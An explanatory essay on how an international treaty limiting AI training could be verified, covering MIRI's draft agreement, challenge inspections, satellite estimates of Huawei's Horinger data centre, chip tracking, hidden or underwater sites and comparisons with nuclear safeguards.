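A government that hides chips from a rival doesn't risk a police search, as a company hiding them from its own government would, because it controls the police. It can put the servers on a military base, have the electricity company falsify its records and jail anyone who talks. Foreign inspectors can enter only with its permission, and it has good reason to suspect that some of them are spies. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the audited government can't control. An audit agreement also has to specify what happens if that government refuses them entry, and no such agreement exists for AI.

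### What the proposals would allow

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either country could refuse. Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in declared buildings. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and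 plants they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

A country that suspected another of having an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site. That would make it hard to drive away a thousand servers, but the operator could still erase the logs. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If 200 buildings looked equally suspicious and one of them held a secret cluster, 20 inspections would have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

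A bigger weakness is that the United States and China could each veto challenge inspections of their own territory. They would be the first two members of an executive council that must approve each inspection by consensus. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspected country can't block a request alone, because stopping one takes three-quarters of the council. A veto would at least look suspicious, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could presume that a country refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

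*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a more gradual approach, in which an International AI Agency would first test frontier models, then develop safeguards with governments, and try out data-centre inspections only in its fifth phase. Losing access to the best chips under the Secure Chips Agreement would be a strong threat to Brazil but a weak one to China, which makes its own chips and already faces US export controls.

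*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification that any such treaty could use. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance alone, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six. But the layers may not fail independently, since a small, loyal team on a military base could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

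### Searching for undeclared sites

The search for hidden data centres would probably start with chip records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's earlier survey of verification methods, recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because few plants make AI chips. But records of who bought a chip don't always show where it is. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could probably find many more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

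Inspectors would also look for the sites themselves. The draft treaty rates how useful each method would be for finding clusters in another country and calculates how quickly each cluster could complete a banned training run.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Chip sales records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
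| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s could therefore break the treaty in less than two weeks, although satellites might never find it. The ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and those for whistleblowers look optimistic because, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The draft's deadlines are optimistic too. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but the estimate in an appendix is two years for the smallest ones.

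A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and cooling equipment. A government could disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests sending inspectors to every smelter.

Smaller sites are much harder to detect by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* considers satellites reliable above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites, with 100,000 chips in total, could work together on one training run while each stayed below the size that satellites reliably detect. Training across many sites is less efficient, but a government might accept that to keep the training secret. It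 could also get the chips from smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, which would fill about 130 of these sites.

A state might also hide a data centre under the sea, where the water would carry away the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 150 to 200 MW, and concludes that thermal cameras probably couldn't find it once it was running, except in calm, shallow water. Construction would be easier to spot, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables needed, and ship trackers can generally follow them.

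Repairs would be a serious obstacle to running a cluster in a sealed capsule on the seabed, because technicians can't easily replace a faulty cable there. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues think a government would be more likely to build underground or disguise a site on land.

### What satellites showed at Horinger

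Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a large site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, then estimates how much heat they could remove and, from that, how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Other buildings on the campus looked almost identical but had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably didn't hold many AI chips.

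The images also showed when the buildings started operating. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025. Coloured smears over the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning, and water vapour and parked cars gave further clues. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running. An intelligence agency watching a similar site would have had 20 months' warning before the first building opened.

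Satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks or whether the racks are full. Epoch AI multiplied the power capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the area, which gave 170 MW for the three working buildings. It then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the company would have had available. It estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

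A wrong guess about the type of chip would change the estimate considerably. At 150 MW per 100,000 chips, the same power could run about 113,000 H100s, which would give the site 40 percent more computing power. Even that would be a small fraction of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. The images are therefore good enough to show that Horinger is far behind the largest American site, but not to check a declaration to the nearest 10,000 chips. Huawei was also open about the project, which began with an official ceremony. Analysts would have much less evidence if a government were hiding a data centre.

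A US-led register would miss Horinger's Ascend chips, among others. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold a total of 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. The 910Cs alone have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s. Inspectors would need records from Huawei and its suppliers to count Ascend chips reliably.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on material accounting, which balances a plant's uranium or plutonium the way a chip register balances an owner's chips. Powders and liquids are hard to measure exactly, so the books rarely balance, and inspectors have to judge whether a gap is too large to be a measurement error.

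If routine inspections leave serious doubts, the IAEA can request a special inspection of other locations. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal strengthened suspicions, but inspectors still could not enter the buildings.

Chips are easier to account for in some ways. Inspectors can count them exactly and give each one a serial number. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, whereas each type of nuclear dual-use equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. A secret factory for advanced chips would also be much harder to build than a secret data centre.

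A chip treaty would start with millions of chips already in use. Most of them do ordinary civilian work, and the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces and find traces of uranium long after someone has removed the material, but chips leave no such traces in a room after they are removed.

Rapid progress in algorithms and chips makes hidden sites harder to find. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. According to MIRI's survey, chips' energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. Together, these would cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year, far faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has ever fallen. A secret project that needs 100 MW today would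 need 21 MW next year and about 4 MW the year after, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably.

Obsolescence also helps inspectors, because hidden chips typically last only a few years, while plutonium remains usable for generations. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searching for hidden sites would fail before tracking new chips did. A treaty signed soon would therefore be much more likely to work than one signed after another ten million chips had gone to unknown owners.

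### Monitoring research

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips because better training methods would let smaller clusters defeat the treaty's purpose while staying within its limits. Its draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with some research on chip design and on training across many sites. Researchers couldn't publish or teach prohibited work. Projects on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. A technical body would decide which research was prohibited.

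Inspectors could easily monitor published papers, but a government running a secret project wouldn't publish its results. If papers on a subject suddenly stop appearing, that can be a clue that the work has become secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. If a treaty banned publication, inspectors would lose that clue, because researchers who obeyed it would stop publishing too.

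The draft therefore proposes monitoring people. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so monitoring those few hundred might be feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method without attracting attention. Interviews would also reveal less if AI models did more of the research.

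This is the least convincing part of the draft. Two governments can agree on what counts as a chip, even if they miscount, but they could argue for months over whether a paper on medical AI also improves general models. Tracking scientists' jobs and questioning them about their ideas would also give repressive governments a new excuse to watch people they already distrust.

### Spying, unequal burdens and trusted equipment

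An inspector who can tell what a chip is computing may also be able to steal the model. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring both the inspected country and the country that requested a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors. Inspectors at monitored training runs couldn't take away data or storage devices. The draft also allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Militaries may not agree to inspections otherwise, but a government would be most likely to hide a banned training run on a military base.

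The burdens would be unequal too. The United States has the larger data centres and, as MIRI acknowledges, would give up its lead in AI. An American engineer could report a secret cluster to the press or the courts, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported one might have to flee the country. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, which would help those who managed to leave. Other countries would have to accept the limits and would have no vote on the council unless it later admitted them.

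Jointly trusted equipment, such as network taps and a shared cluster for re-running declared work, could reduce the need for inspectors to see secrets. Each government would first have to be sure that the other hadn't put a backdoor in the equipment. MIRI's survey calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since either side might distrust chips from any company in the supply chain.

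| Method | What exists | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Governments and private analysts use them now | Finding small or disguised AI sites |
| National intelligence | Agencies already collect it | Convincing other countries without revealing sources |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Getting staff to expose a secret state project |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | The IAEA has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites | Using them in AI data centres under a treaty |
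| Security features in chips | Some current chips have them | Resisting a government that owns the chip |
| Network taps and power sensors | Designs and some components | A complete system that a government can't fool |
| Jointly trusted clusters | Proposals only | Whether rivals would trust the same hardware |

Existing methods are best at finding large sites. Checking what declared chips are doing without exposing secrets depends mostly on equipment that nobody has shown can withstand a hostile government. A 2024 study estimated that robust chip security would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, MIRI knew of no significant progress and thought it would take another two to five years.

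A simpler option in MIRI's survey is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links internally but only a slow link to the outside. It could still run models that answer users' questions, but it would exchange data with other groups too slowly to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and keep watching the site, but they wouldn't need to see any code. The main risk is that someone will invent a training method that needs less communication, which is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research on such methods.

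Rival governments could test these methods before signing anything. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of verifying a treaty that their governments had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. The treaty came into force in 1990. The United States and China could run a similar trial on a cluster of old chips, with a model that neither side would mind losing.
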